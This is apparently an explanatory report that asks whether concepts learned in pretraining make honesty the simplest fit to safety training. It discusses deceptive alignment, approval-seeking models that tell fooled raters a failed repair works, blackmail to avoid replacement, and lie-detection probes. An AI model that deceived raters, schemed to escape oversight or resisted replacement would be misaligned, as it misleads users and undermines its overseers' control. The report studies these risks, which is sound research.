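# Do the human concepts a language model learns in pretraining make intended safety behaviour the simplest fit to its safety training?

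## The optimistic claim and its five premises

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, process an enormous amount of human writing before developers start training them to be honest or harmless. In that writing, people lie, confess, obey, refuse and argue about all of it. Some researchers think this order makes alignment easier than it once looked. If a model already contains something close to the human concept of honesty, using that concept may be the simplest way to fit examples of honest behaviour, and training may well produce a model that is honest in new situations too. Critics answer that the model also contains many other, less desirable concepts that fit the same examples.

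### From text prediction to safety training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network's internal numbers, or weights, to make it better at predicting what comes next in large amounts of text. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It continues whatever kind of text the prompt begins, whether that is a medical leaflet or a scam letter.

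Fine-tuning is further training that starts from those weights. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) divides the usual procedure into two parts. Instruction fine-tuning uses prompts paired with suitable answers to make a model better at doing what users ask. Preference fine-tuning uses judgments about answers and is also meant to make the model honest and harmless. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect prompts likely to draw out bad behaviour, and raters (people or other models) judge the answers. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to predict these judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes such a network as an approximation of human preferences that turns a text into a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to give answers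 with high predicted scores. Here, safety training means any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that aims to make a model honest, harmless or deferential.

The developer wants honesty, but no step in this process measures it directly. The rater supplies a judgment, the reward model predicts that judgment, and training adjusts the language model to raise the prediction.

A concept may be present inside the model as a representation, which is a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks some feature of its input or output. At each step of its computation, the model holds a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space, so that the more strongly the text shows the concept, the further the point lies in that direction. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a paper on training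 models towards compassion, mentions honesty, helpfulness and political orientation as concepts of this kind.

For safety, developers want a model to have a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones that never came up in training. A representation alone doesn't provide this, since a model might use its representation of honesty to write a convincing liar in a novel.

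### Ten thousand rated answers

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 rated answers to users' questions. The intended disposition is "do not deceive the user". The raters are conscientious, so they reward accurate answers and mark down every falsehood they notice.

A model could instead learn to say what the rater will approve of. It would behave exactly as the honest model does on almost all of the 10,000 answers, because raters approve of honest answers and disapprove of the lies they catch. A tendency like this, which differs from the intended disposition but gives the same behaviour on the training data, is called a proxy disposition.

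Avoiding deception and seeking approval lead to different answers when the rater can be fooled. Suppose a user asks whether a software repair works. The model's internal activity represents that the repair fails, but the rater cannot run the software and would rate a confident "yes" highly. A model that avoids deceiving the user reports the failure, while a model that seeks approval says yes. Such a case is a distinguishing example. A few may be among the 10,000 answers, where the ratings favour the proxy because the rater produced them. Many more will arise after training, when people use the model for tasks no rater looked at.

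When both dispositions fit the data, which one the network learns depends on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one solution over another that fits equally well. The optimistic claim concerns the inductive bias of a network that has already been pretrained. Its defenders expect this bias to favour simple solutions, and they think pretraining has made the intended disposition simple. By this they mean that a pretrained model should need little further specification or change to act on the relevant concept.

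### Where the claim came from

The argument predates ChatGPT and appears in John Wentworth's 2020 forum post *Alignment By Default*. The post first describes a simulation that tracks every molecule in several people's bodies. The simulation predicts everything they say and do, so in one sense it contains everything there is to know about what they value. But nobody could use it to give an AI its aims, because nothing in it identifies which arrangement of molecules corresponds to their values. Wentworth calls this missing piece the "embedding" of values in the model, which is close to what "representation" means in this report.

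Trees pose the same puzzle, since a molecular simulation of a forest does not single them out either. But networks trained only to predict often do, across various architectures and data sets, and sometimes with one neuron or one direction in activation space. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps whatever information matters far away and drops the rest. The exact positions of the molecules in a leaf make no difference across a field, because noise in the air wipes out their effects, so a network with limited capacity benefits from using the summary. Wentworth suggested that a network might learn human values as part of its concept of a human, much as it learns branching patterns as part of its concept of a tree.

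He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple embedding of human values. The next step is training on data about what people want, which is at best a proxy for their values. If the system already has a simple embedding of those values, it can score well by using it, and the values themselves become "a proxy for our proxy". Assuming the embedding exists, he gave this step only a 10 to 20% chance, partly because the data must be good enough to point at human values but too poor to reveal how the ratings were produced. The two figures multiply to between 7 and 14%, and his overall estimate for "alignment by default", the path his post put forward, was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long run. Roughly two thirds of the doubt was about whether training would use the embedding, and the rest was about whether a simple embedding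 would form at all.

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrated the idea with a stranger who shares no language with you and points at two power outlets in turn. You take the stranger to mean power outlets, and not "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", although both fit. Two examples are enough because one of the concepts is already prominent in your mind. Byrnes also pointed out that a system trained on human language can acquire a concept of human values without any theory of natural abstractions, since people use the phrase and the system has to predict their words. He did not find this reassuring, because the popular concept is full of contradictions and he expected an AI that pursued it to put on displays of virtue. He thought the 10% estimate was much too high.

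A reviewer recast the claim in terms of learning theory. Labels are scarce, but a learner can build a good model of the world from plentiful unlabelled observations. If the rule behind the labels has a short description given that model, the learner needs far fewer labels to find it. On this reading, 10,000 ratings might be enough to pick out honesty if a network already has the concept, though they could never teach it from nothing. Wentworth complained that almost everyone had missed a subtlety. He was confident that the *inputs* to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more across cultures.

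Large language models made the argument more specific. In this version, pretraining gives the model representations of human values and of obedience, and fine-tuning only has to link them to the model's output. The link is simple, and it reduces training error more readily than misaligned solutions would. Optimists usually compare it with deceptive alignment. David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, defines this as a model with proxy goals that becomes aware of its situation and cooperates during training so that it can escape oversight and defect later. Such a model needs a good understanding of its own situation, a goal that extends beyond the training episode, and skill at planning and deception, which together are much more complex than one link to an existing concept.

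Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave the view its most confident statement in "AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that the essay conflated two claims. He wrote that an AI's ability to figure out what humans want was "never under dispute", but on whether it would care, his answer was "nope; not by default; that's the hard bit". Pope answered that Soares had misread them. He said their point was that a system can easily learn human values and base its decisions on them, so as systems grow more capable, an aligned one will arrive before one able to destroy civilisation. Both accepted that a capable model would have the concept of what humans want, but they disagreed about whether having it makes the model likely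 to act on it.

Byrnes objected mainly to the same essay's scope in his longer reply, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He found many of the optimistic claims plausible if future AI learns as today's language models do, though he found many of the pessimistic claims plausible in that case too. But he expected future AI to learn in some other way, in which case the essay would not apply.

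More recent statements tend to be milder. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), grants that a system can know what "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" mean without being moved by them. He argues only that understanding these concepts so early makes them more likely to structure the system's motivations. He contrasts this with natural selection, which pessimists often use as a model of how training goes wrong. Evolution could not have aimed human motives at inclusive genetic fitness, because humans had no such concept until recently, whereas a language model has the concept of honesty long before safety training starts. Still, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that the motives of AIs built with current techniques will remain strange, and he bases his hopes for safety mostly on other grounds.

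The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) goes further. It argues that pretraining gives a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and of how ideas like help and harm relate, and that post-training selects within this prior rather than creating anything new. In a functional sense, the base model already knows what helpful behaviour looks like, and post-training makes that behaviour the default. The essay says it would count against this view if base models' tendency towards human behaviour did not vary with the framing of the prompt, or if post-training aligned an agent just as readily without earlier training on human data. These are fair tests of whether pretraining helps, but they could not distinguish an honest model from an approval-seeking one, since both would draw on human text.

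Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives a practitioner's version of the optimistic claim in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He reports that "simple interventions are very effective" at steering models towards aligned behaviour. His example is agentic misalignment, where a model acting on its own does something like blackmail people to avoid being replaced. He says that some supervised examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model brought the measured rate to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike does not attribute this to pretrained concepts, and he regards the alignment of superhuman systems as unsolved. He also notes that models can be steered towards misaligned behaviour, and that making an evil version of Claude would be "pretty easy".

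### The argument in five premises

These authors differ in emphasis, and none of them sets the argument out in full. Put together, it needs something like the following.

1. POSSESSION: the base model has the concepts that people mean by words such as "honesty", "harm" and "deference".
2. CHEAP USE: making the model's behaviour depend on those concepts takes only a small change.
3. FIT: the intended disposition fits the safety data at least as well as any rival.
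4. SELECTION: training settles on the cheapest disposition that fits.
5. DEARER RIVALS: no proxy that fits is as cheap.

It follows that safety training produces the intended disposition. To see which premises this conclusion needs, let *D* be the set of dispositions that fit the data best, and let *c*(*d*) be the complexity that disposition *d* adds. Under SELECTION, training picks the member of *D* with the lowest *c*. Under FIT, the intended disposition is in *D*, and under DEARER RIVALS, every other member of *D* has a higher *c*. These three premises are enough for the conclusion. POSSESSION and CHEAP USE support DEARER RIVALS by giving a reason to think that the intended disposition adds little complexity. Strictly, training would still select honesty if it added a lot of complexity, as long as approval-seeking added more.

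Wentworth's estimates correspond roughly to this list. His 70% is for POSSESSION, in the strong sense that the concept has a simple embedding, and his 10 to 20% covers most of the rest of the list.

If POSSESSION fails, the most likely reason is that the model has a concept close to honesty but not identical to it, perhaps "makes only literally true statements", and training ties its behaviour to that concept. The model then avoids false sentences but misleads users with true ones. More ratings would help only if they included cases where the two concepts differ and the raters noticed. If the model has no usable concept at all, pretraining doesn't provide the expected advantage, and the 10,000 ratings have to teach honesty from scratch.

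Soares had in mind a failure of CHEAP USE. The model has the concept and can apply it when asked whether a statement is a lie, but its behaviour depends on other things. Training would have to connect the concept to behaviour, and teaching surface habits, such as hedging and apologising in the right places, might require a smaller change. Optimists have different explanations for why the change needed to use the concept should be small. Some think training would link a representation to the output, and others think it would shift the model towards an honest character, or persona, that the base model can already simulate.

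If FIT fails, honesty's simplicity may not help. Suppose raters were fooled in 40 of the 10,000 cases. Approval-seeking then matches all of the ratings, but honesty misses 40 and so is no longer in *D*. A learner that tolerates a few errors to get a simpler solution might still learn honesty, but one that keeps reducing its error would tend to move away from it.

Without SELECTION, the other premises could all be true and the optimistic claim still wouldn't follow. Training might favour whatever the model learns first, or whatever brings the largest early gain in reward, and neither need be the simplest solution in the sense in which honesty is simple. Pope's reply to Soares relies on the order in which a system learns things, which is different from claiming that training eventually selects the simplest disposition.

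Critics mostly challenge DEARER RIVALS. Human writing is full of people who tell others what they want to hear, so a base model presumably has a concept of approval as well as one of honesty. If acting on approval is as simple as acting on honesty, a preference for simple solutions gives no reason to expect the honest model. If it is simpler, the same preference favours the approval-seeking one. The complexity of deceptive alignment doesn't count against this rival, because a model can seek a rater's approval one answer at a time, with no hidden long-term plan. Wheaton expressly leaves aside models that optimise directly for reward, and the approval-seeker among the 10,000 answers closely resembles them.

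## What "simplest" means for a model that is already trained

In the optimistic argument, training settles on the disposition that adds the least complexity, *c*(*d*), but we have not yet specified how to measure *c*. People who write about neural networks use "simplicity" to mean at least four different quantities, and approval-seeking can be simpler than honesty on one of them and more complex on another.

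### Four senses of "simple"

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, applies a similar idea to trained networks and asks how much code it would take to write down the algorithm that the weights carry out. The answer depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts it by at most a constant, because a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length. Discussions of the subject often ignore the constant for this reason. Carlsmith, who goes through the simplicity arguments for deceptive alignment in *Scheming AIs*, isn't sure that it is harmless. If honesty and approval-seeking differ by ten bits, a constant of a few hundred bits could change which one is simpler.

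Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by counting the parameters a network uses to encode the algorithm. This measure doesn't involve a programming language, and parameters are a resource that training has to divide among many uses. He leaves open exactly how to count them.

A third measure, which applies only to a model that is already trained, is how little the pretrained weights have to change. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) use a version of it in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They describe only the update (the difference between the pretrained and the fine-tuned weights), since anyone who has the pretrained model can use the update to rebuild the fine-tuned one. They assign each possible update a prior probability proportional to 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of its shortest description, so each extra bit halves the probability.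 From this they derive a guarantee that an update which compresses well and earns high reward on the training prompts will also earn high reward on new prompts of the same kind. The guarantee holds however one finds the update, so it gives no reason to think that training tends to find short ones. It also concerns only reward, and an approval-seeking model also earns high reward.

One can measure change in a model's answers instead of its weights. Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model's output probabilities. If π₀(*y*) is the probability that the pretrained model gives answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is a model whose probabilities are proportional to π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β). *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as a Bayesian update,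 with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The penalty depends only on the answers, so although it resembles the preference for small changes that an optimist needs, it cannot separate honesty from approval-seeking on prompts where both give the same answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a related problem. Training for helpfulness might act like telling the pretrained model "This is a very helpful AI", but it might equally act like telling it "This is an AI pretending to be helpful".

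Finally, some people call a hypothesis simple when they mean only that it has a high prior probability. Suppose any of a thousand townspeople might be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and in this sense it is simpler for that reason alone. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and distinguishes it from Occam's razor, the claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent measure are also more likely to be true. That claim could be false. If SELECTION relied on trivial simplicity instead, the premise would be true by definition, because "simplest" would only mean "most likely to be found by training".

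Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound, a theorem often cited in this area, has the same weakness. The bound is roughly that, if one picks a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular function at least halves, up to a constant factor, with each extra bit of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. From the summary he had read, the proof seemed to work by assigning the shortest codes to the most probable functions, which is possible for any distribution. He gives more credit to experiments that measured simplicity independently, by how far a standard compression method could shrink a description of the function. In those experiments, randomly chosen parameters did favour simple functions. This is evidence about networks with random weights, but safety training starts from a model that is already trained.

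### What pretraining has already paid for

For a pretrained model, simplicity depends on how much more must be specified or changed to make the model act on a concept, given what it has already learned. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, this is *K*(*d* | *M*), the length of the shortest description of a disposition *d* for someone who already has the model *M*. The length without *M* is *K*(*d*).

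The two can differ greatly. A program that defined honesty from scratch would have to define belief, assertion and the intention to mislead, and describe enough of the world to tell truth from falsehood. But an approval-seeking model needs most of this too, because predicting what the rater will approve of means predicting which falsehoods the rater will catch, and that requires some grasp of what is false. Any complexity that both dispositions share doesn't affect which is simpler. Hubinger uses the same reasoning. He splits a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for pursuing goals and the goal itself, and assumes that the first two are much the same in all well-performing candidates, so only the goals differ in complexity. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls the relevant measure "description complexity given a good world model".

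Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's post, argued that once a model has a concept, a goal would refer to it in the model's own vocabulary rather than duplicate it, and that this reference would be very simple to specify. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of things imperfect and impermanent. Wabi-sabi may well be harder to learn, but for someone who has both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more machinery than pursuing pleasure.

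The remaining description length may still be considerable, because a reference can pick out the wrong thing. Hubinger's example is a duckling that takes the first thing it sees to be its mother. This rule is short and usually works, but a duckling raised by people ends up following a person. A rule that always found the mother would be longer. A language model also has several concepts similar to "honesty", such as making literally true statements, or whatever this particular rater counts as honest. Distinguishing between them takes extra bits, and the intended concept is not guaranteed to need the fewest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accordingly predicts that "satisfy human preferences" will remain fairly complex to specify, even for a model that understands the world perfectly.

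*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measured how little a trained model has to change to improve at a task, at least for arithmetic. It froze all of a language model's roughly 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers, using fixed random matrices to spread their effects through the network. Reinforcement learning on a set of school mathematics problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, within five points of what training every weight achieved. Nobody could write a program that solves word problems in the 208 bits these numbers take up, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Larger models also needed smaller updates to reach a given share of their best performance.

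Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers on worked answers got the model only to 83%, and matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. Morris and colleagues suggest that in supervised training the model has to absorb every detail of the sample answers, relevant or not, whereas a reward carries a few bits of information about what matters. The size of the update needed therefore depends on the training method as well as the concept. These results are encouraging for the premise of CHEAP USE, but the model had already been through instruction tuning and may have met similar problems in pretraining. An arithmetic answer is also right or wrong regardless of what a rater thinks. An equally small update might be enough to make a model seek approval.

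### Carlsmith's two estimates

Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters a model could save by learning a simpler rival goal, starting with the case where it has to learn the concept of honesty from scratch. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. That leaves about a million parameters per concept on average. A rival goal that needed only one parameter would save 999,999, or roughly a millionth of the network. Honesty might need more parameters than the average concept, but Carlsmith thinks the estimate is conservative. He also thinks this is the wrong comparison, since even a scheming model would need the concept of honesty.

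His other estimate is of the number of parameters needed to point to a concept the model already has. Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, that could in principle become goals. Each can have a different 50-bit label, so the average label need be no longer than 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter and the intended goal has a label of average length, a rival goal could save at most about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith concludes that the differences are plausibly "very small indeed".

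Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training would favour simplicity. Carlsmith considers two explanations. The first is that simplicity matters only because it helps a model earn reward, since a goal that takes up fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks. He finds this explanation most compelling, and if it is correct, so is his conclusion, because 50 spare parameters in a trillion would add almost no reward. The second is that the learning method favours simple solutions even when they earn no extra reward. The advantage would then depend on how steeply the preference falls with each extra bit, not on the share of the network saved. Under the prior that Zhu and colleagues use, a disposition that is 50 bits simpler starts with odds of 2^50 to 1, or about 10^15 to 1, in its favour, whatever the size of the network.

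Carlsmith says he doesn't assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, so this isn't a mistake on his part. It is more of a problem for an optimist who uses his estimate. If differences of 50 bits are too small to make training produce a deceptive model, they are also too small to make it produce an honest one, and the optimistic argument depends on simplicity having that effect. An optimist would therefore find it hard to maintain both that simplicity hardly matters and that it favours honesty.

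### How quickly evidence overturns a head start

Suppose approval-seeking takes 10 fewer bits to specify than honesty, and each extra bit halves the prior probability. An ideal Bayesian learner would then start with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of approval-seeking and multiply those odds by the strength of the evidence.

Suppose the model is then trained on an example that distinguishes the two rules, such as the failed software repair, with a rater who happens to be able to run the software. If labels are right 95% of the time, a label favouring the honest answer has a probability of 0.95 if honesty is the correct rule. If approval-seeking is the correct rule, that label must be an error, which has a probability of 0.05. The ratio is 19 to 1, or about 4.25 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 19). One such label cuts the odds in favour of approval-seeking from 1,024 to about 54 to 1, and a second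 cuts them to less than 3 to 1. After a third, honesty leads by nearly 7 to 1. Each label favouring the approval-seeking answer cancels one favouring the honest answer, so the odds depend on the difference between the two counts.

Twelve net examples would be enough to overcome even Carlsmith's 50 bits. He makes a similar point about the argument that most possible goals would lead to scheming. If each training step halves the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome a prior of 2^100 to 1 in favour of scheming, and a large training run has far more steps than that. But the steps have to favour the intended goal. On an ordinary question, where honesty and approval-seeking recommend the same answer, the label is equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and even ten thousand such ratings leave the odds at 1,024 to 1.

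Label quality also matters. If raters got the difficult cases right only 60% of the time, each net example would provide about 0.58 bits, and overturning the 10-bit lead would take 18 net examples, or around 90 in all. This assumes that mistakes are random, but the raters who were fooled in 40 of the 10,000 cases all erred in the same direction. For a learner that expects 5% random error, those 40 labels provide about 170 bits in favour of approval-seeking. Collecting more ratings from the same people would add to the lead.

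A learner without the concept of honesty might need a million more bits to specify honesty than to specify its rival. By the same arithmetic, making up that difference would take about 235,000 net distinguishing examples, but the developer has only 10,000 ratings altogether. If pretraining reduced the gap to 50 bits, a dozen well-chosen questions could close it, provided that someone can think of the questions and label them correctly.

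Hubinger measures the difficulty of alignment in "bits underwater". A modest fix might close a deficit of 10 bits, while a deficit of 10,000 could require rebuilding the training process. Hubinger has in mind deceptive models that behave perfectly throughout training, so no training example can distinguish them from aligned models. The bits needed to rule them out would have to come from something other than behaviour, such as tools that examine a model's internal workings early in training.

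### When the head start grows with the data

The odds example treats simplicity as a fixed advantage. In singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, the advantage grows with the amount of data.

The theory considers a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior over all possible settings of a network's weights and gives more weight to settings that predict the data well. To compare two solutions, one compares the regions of settings around them. The free energy *F* of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight it receives, so the region with the lower *F* wins, and the difference between two values of *F* is the logarithm of the odds. For large amounts of data, and leaving out smaller terms,

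*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

Here *n* is the number of examples and *L* is the solution's average loss per example, a measure of how badly it predicts them. The first term is the total penalty for the solution's errors, and the second is the penalty for its complexity, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains λ by asking how many weight settings do almost as well as the best one. Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its loss is *a*² + *b*². The loss is zero only when both weights are zero, and the settings with a loss below some small ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If the loss is *a*²*b*² instead, it is zero whenever either weight is zero. The good settings then form a cross along the two axes, and as ε falls, its area shrinks only about as fast as the square root of ε. λ is the exponent of ε, which is 1 for the disc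 and ½ for the cross. Both networks have two parameters, but the second is simpler in this sense because its weights need less precision. With *n* examples, the data can rule out settings that are worse than the best by more than about 1/*n*. The share of settings that remains is proportional to *n*^(−λ), and the negative of its logarithm is λ log *n*.

This is close to the idea that simple means probable, but it isn't trivial. λ is defined separately, by the shape of the loss, and it is a theorem that a Bayesian learner favours a small λ.

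The two terms grow at different rates. Suppose a simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher per example than an accurate one's, but its λ is 5 lower. The table shows both sides of the comparison, using natural logarithms.

| Examples (*n*) | Price of the simple solution's extra errors (0.01*n*) | Its saving on complexity (5 log *n*) | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 23.0 | simple |
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | simple |
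| 4,200 | 42 | 41.7 | nearly even |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | accurate |

Below about 4,200 examples, the odds favour the simple solution even though it fits the data measurably worse. They are about 45 billion to 1 in its favour at 1,000 examples and more than 10^23 to 1 against it by 10,000.

If the two solutions fit equally well, this reversal does not happen, and the odds favour the simpler one by roughly *n*^5 to 1, or 10^20 to 1 at 10,000 examples. More data of the same kind lowers the odds of the complex solution further, whereas in the earlier example it just didn't help.

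In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to alignment. They imagine developers who write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and who make the aligned behaviour the single best fit to the training data. The model might still learn a shortcut that complies on most inputs and is simpler because it skips the edge cases and fine moral distinctions. With too little data, a Bayesian learner would prefer the shortcut. The premise FIT holds in full here, but training still goes wrong because the learner accepts some extra error in exchange for simplicity. They add that compressing a finished model to run on phones or robots might make the problem worse, since compression also gives up accuracy for simplicity.

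The argument shows how misalignment could arise, but it depends on the aligned solution having the higher λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base that assumption on the general idea that human values are complicated. An optimist would reply that the pretrained model already contains those complications. The formula can't easily settle this, because the approximation drops the term where most of the benefit of pretraining would appear. Any smooth prior that gives some probability to every setting of the weights leads to the same λ, so replacing a prior centred on random weights with one centred on the pretrained weights changes only that term, which doesn't grow with *n*. With a few thousand examples and a prior that sharply favours small changes, the dropped term could easily outweigh the difference in λ.

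### Whether gradient descent behaves like this

Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on a small batch of examples. Bayesian inference would take far too much computation. Levine calls it a central open question whether Watanabe's geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. A mathematical study, *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), says that, before any analysis, there is "little reason" to expect such methods to prefer the solutions with low λ. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but describes its link to the stages of ordinary training as conjecture.

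Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some evidence for the link from an experiment by Liam Carroll and others. It trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. During training, the networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to one that had memorised the training problems, with a higher λ and a lower loss. The formula predicts this order if one treats training steps as a growing number of examples. A preference for simplicity helped in this experiment because the simpler solution was the general one. But as Levine notes, the theory does not establish whether the solution it favours is the intended behaviour or a shortcut that imitates it.

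Predicting which policy a model will learn is difficult even in tiny cases. Levine describes a game in which an agent learns to collect a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "move right" both fit the training data perfectly. If the game is reduced to one dimension and the agent chooses moves with a linear rule, mathematicians can prove which policy gradient descent will learn, and the result depends on how the inputs are encoded. The problem is open for a network with one hidden layer of two units.

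In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) work out exactly how pretraining affects gradient descent in diagonal linear networks, a very simple type of network in which each input feature passes through its own weights without mixing with the others. They train such a network on one task and then on a second task that many solutions would fit. They prove that gradient descent reaches the solution with the lowest total penalty, summed over the features it uses. In one limiting case, the penalty for using a feature with strength *b* is *b*²/|*p*|, where *p* is the strength the feature acquired in pretraining, so a feature that pretraining made four times as strong has a quarter of the penalty at the same *b*.

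This makes the idea of added complexity precise without assuming that the learner is Bayesian. In two other limiting cases, however, the penalty is |*b*| or *b*², and pretraining makes no difference. Which case applies depends mainly on how large the initial weights are and how their size is divided between the layers. Between the extremes, the more strongly a network favours features it already has, the less it can favour solutions that use only a few features. When Anguita and colleagues varied the same choices in an image-recognition network, how well it generalised after fine-tuning changed broadly as the theory predicted.

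A solution is simpler if it relies on a feature that pretraining made strong, whatever that feature is. If a base model's feature for approval were four times as strong as its feature for honesty, and either could fit the ratings at the same value of *b*, approval-seeking would be the simpler solution by a factor of four.

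## Whether models hold the intended concepts of honesty, harm and deference

POSSESSION, the premise that a base model already has the intended concepts, could hold for one concept and fail for another. Researchers have looked hardest for a concept of honesty and somewhat less hard for one of harm. People still disagree about whether deference is a single concept.

### Concepts that different learners share

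Wentworth's tree example illustrates the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that different learners predicting the same world will end up with many of the same concepts, because the world determines which summaries are worth keeping. Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* that even if this is the wrong way to think about the subject, networks have simple representations of so many complicated things that human values could well be among them.

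Byrnes agreed with much of this in his reply, but he thought that shared concepts come from the learner as well as from the world. Brains and, to a lesser extent, image networks have a built-in bias towards patterns that recur, stay in one place and consist of smaller patterns close together. He also thought naturalness was a matter of degree. Anybody can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but it would come to mind long after "tree".

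Byrnes then distinguished two meanings of "human values". One is whatever an ideal philosopher would settle on after very long reflection, which he said he wouldn't recognise even if he saw ten examples. The other is the popular concept that a model picks up from human text. The same distinction applies to honesty, harm and deference. Pretraining will teach a model how people use these words, but developers may want something more exact.

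Lying seems a good candidate for a natural abstraction. Whether a witness lied affects what the police find, what the jury decides and what the newspapers print a year later, so tracking it helps a network predict text about trials. It also helps to track whether the witness sounded sincere and whether the jury liked her.

### Four meanings of honesty

In the earlier example, a user asks whether a software repair works. If it doesn't, the answer "no" is true. But if the model's internal activity represents the repair as working, the model would be lying if it answered "no", and sincere but wrong if it answered "yes". A model that answers "all the tests passed", while representing that the tests miss the fault, says only what it believes but still misleads the user. Any of these answers could begin with "I want to be completely candid with you".

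Saying what is true, saying what one believes, not misleading and sounding sincere are four different things. The intended disposition in the running example, "do not deceive the user", requires a model to say what it believes and not to mislead. It does not require the model to be right, which is a matter of accuracy, or to sound sincere, which a good liar also does.

Most experiments test only whether a model says what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first asks a model about a fact under neutral conditions, then pressures it to say something else. It counts a lie when the second answer contradicts the first, whether or not the first was correct. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. As evidence that they do, the paper reports that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions about the same fact. Here, a model "believes" whatever it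 consistently asserts when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise.

### How a probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. To train one, researchers might give a model 600 true and 600 false statements and record its activations at one layer. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, these are 8,192 numbers for each word or word fragment. The researchers average these numbers over each statement to get a list **h**, then fit a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w** · **h** + *b* is high for false statements and low for true ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores a new text by how far the text's activations lie along that direction.

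Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC. For a lie detector, this is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

A probe that learns to separate true statements from false ones may not detect lying. Many researchers therefore train probes on instruction pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in detail. The model processes the same words, such as "The blue whale is the", once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The researchers discard the end of the sentence, where it becomes true or false, so the probe can only pick up the difference in instructions.

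Early probes, from 2022 to 2024, did well on simple facts but made basic errors. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that one well-known probe misclassified its own training statements once they added a "not". *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists other features that probes had picked up instead of truth, including how probable the text was and whether the scenario involved deception. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and others reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on more strategic lies, such as a simulated trader hiding insider dealing, and reported catching at least 96% of lies with false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in how the released code set the 1% false-alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the 96% figure to 73.2%.

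### New topics and new kinds of lie

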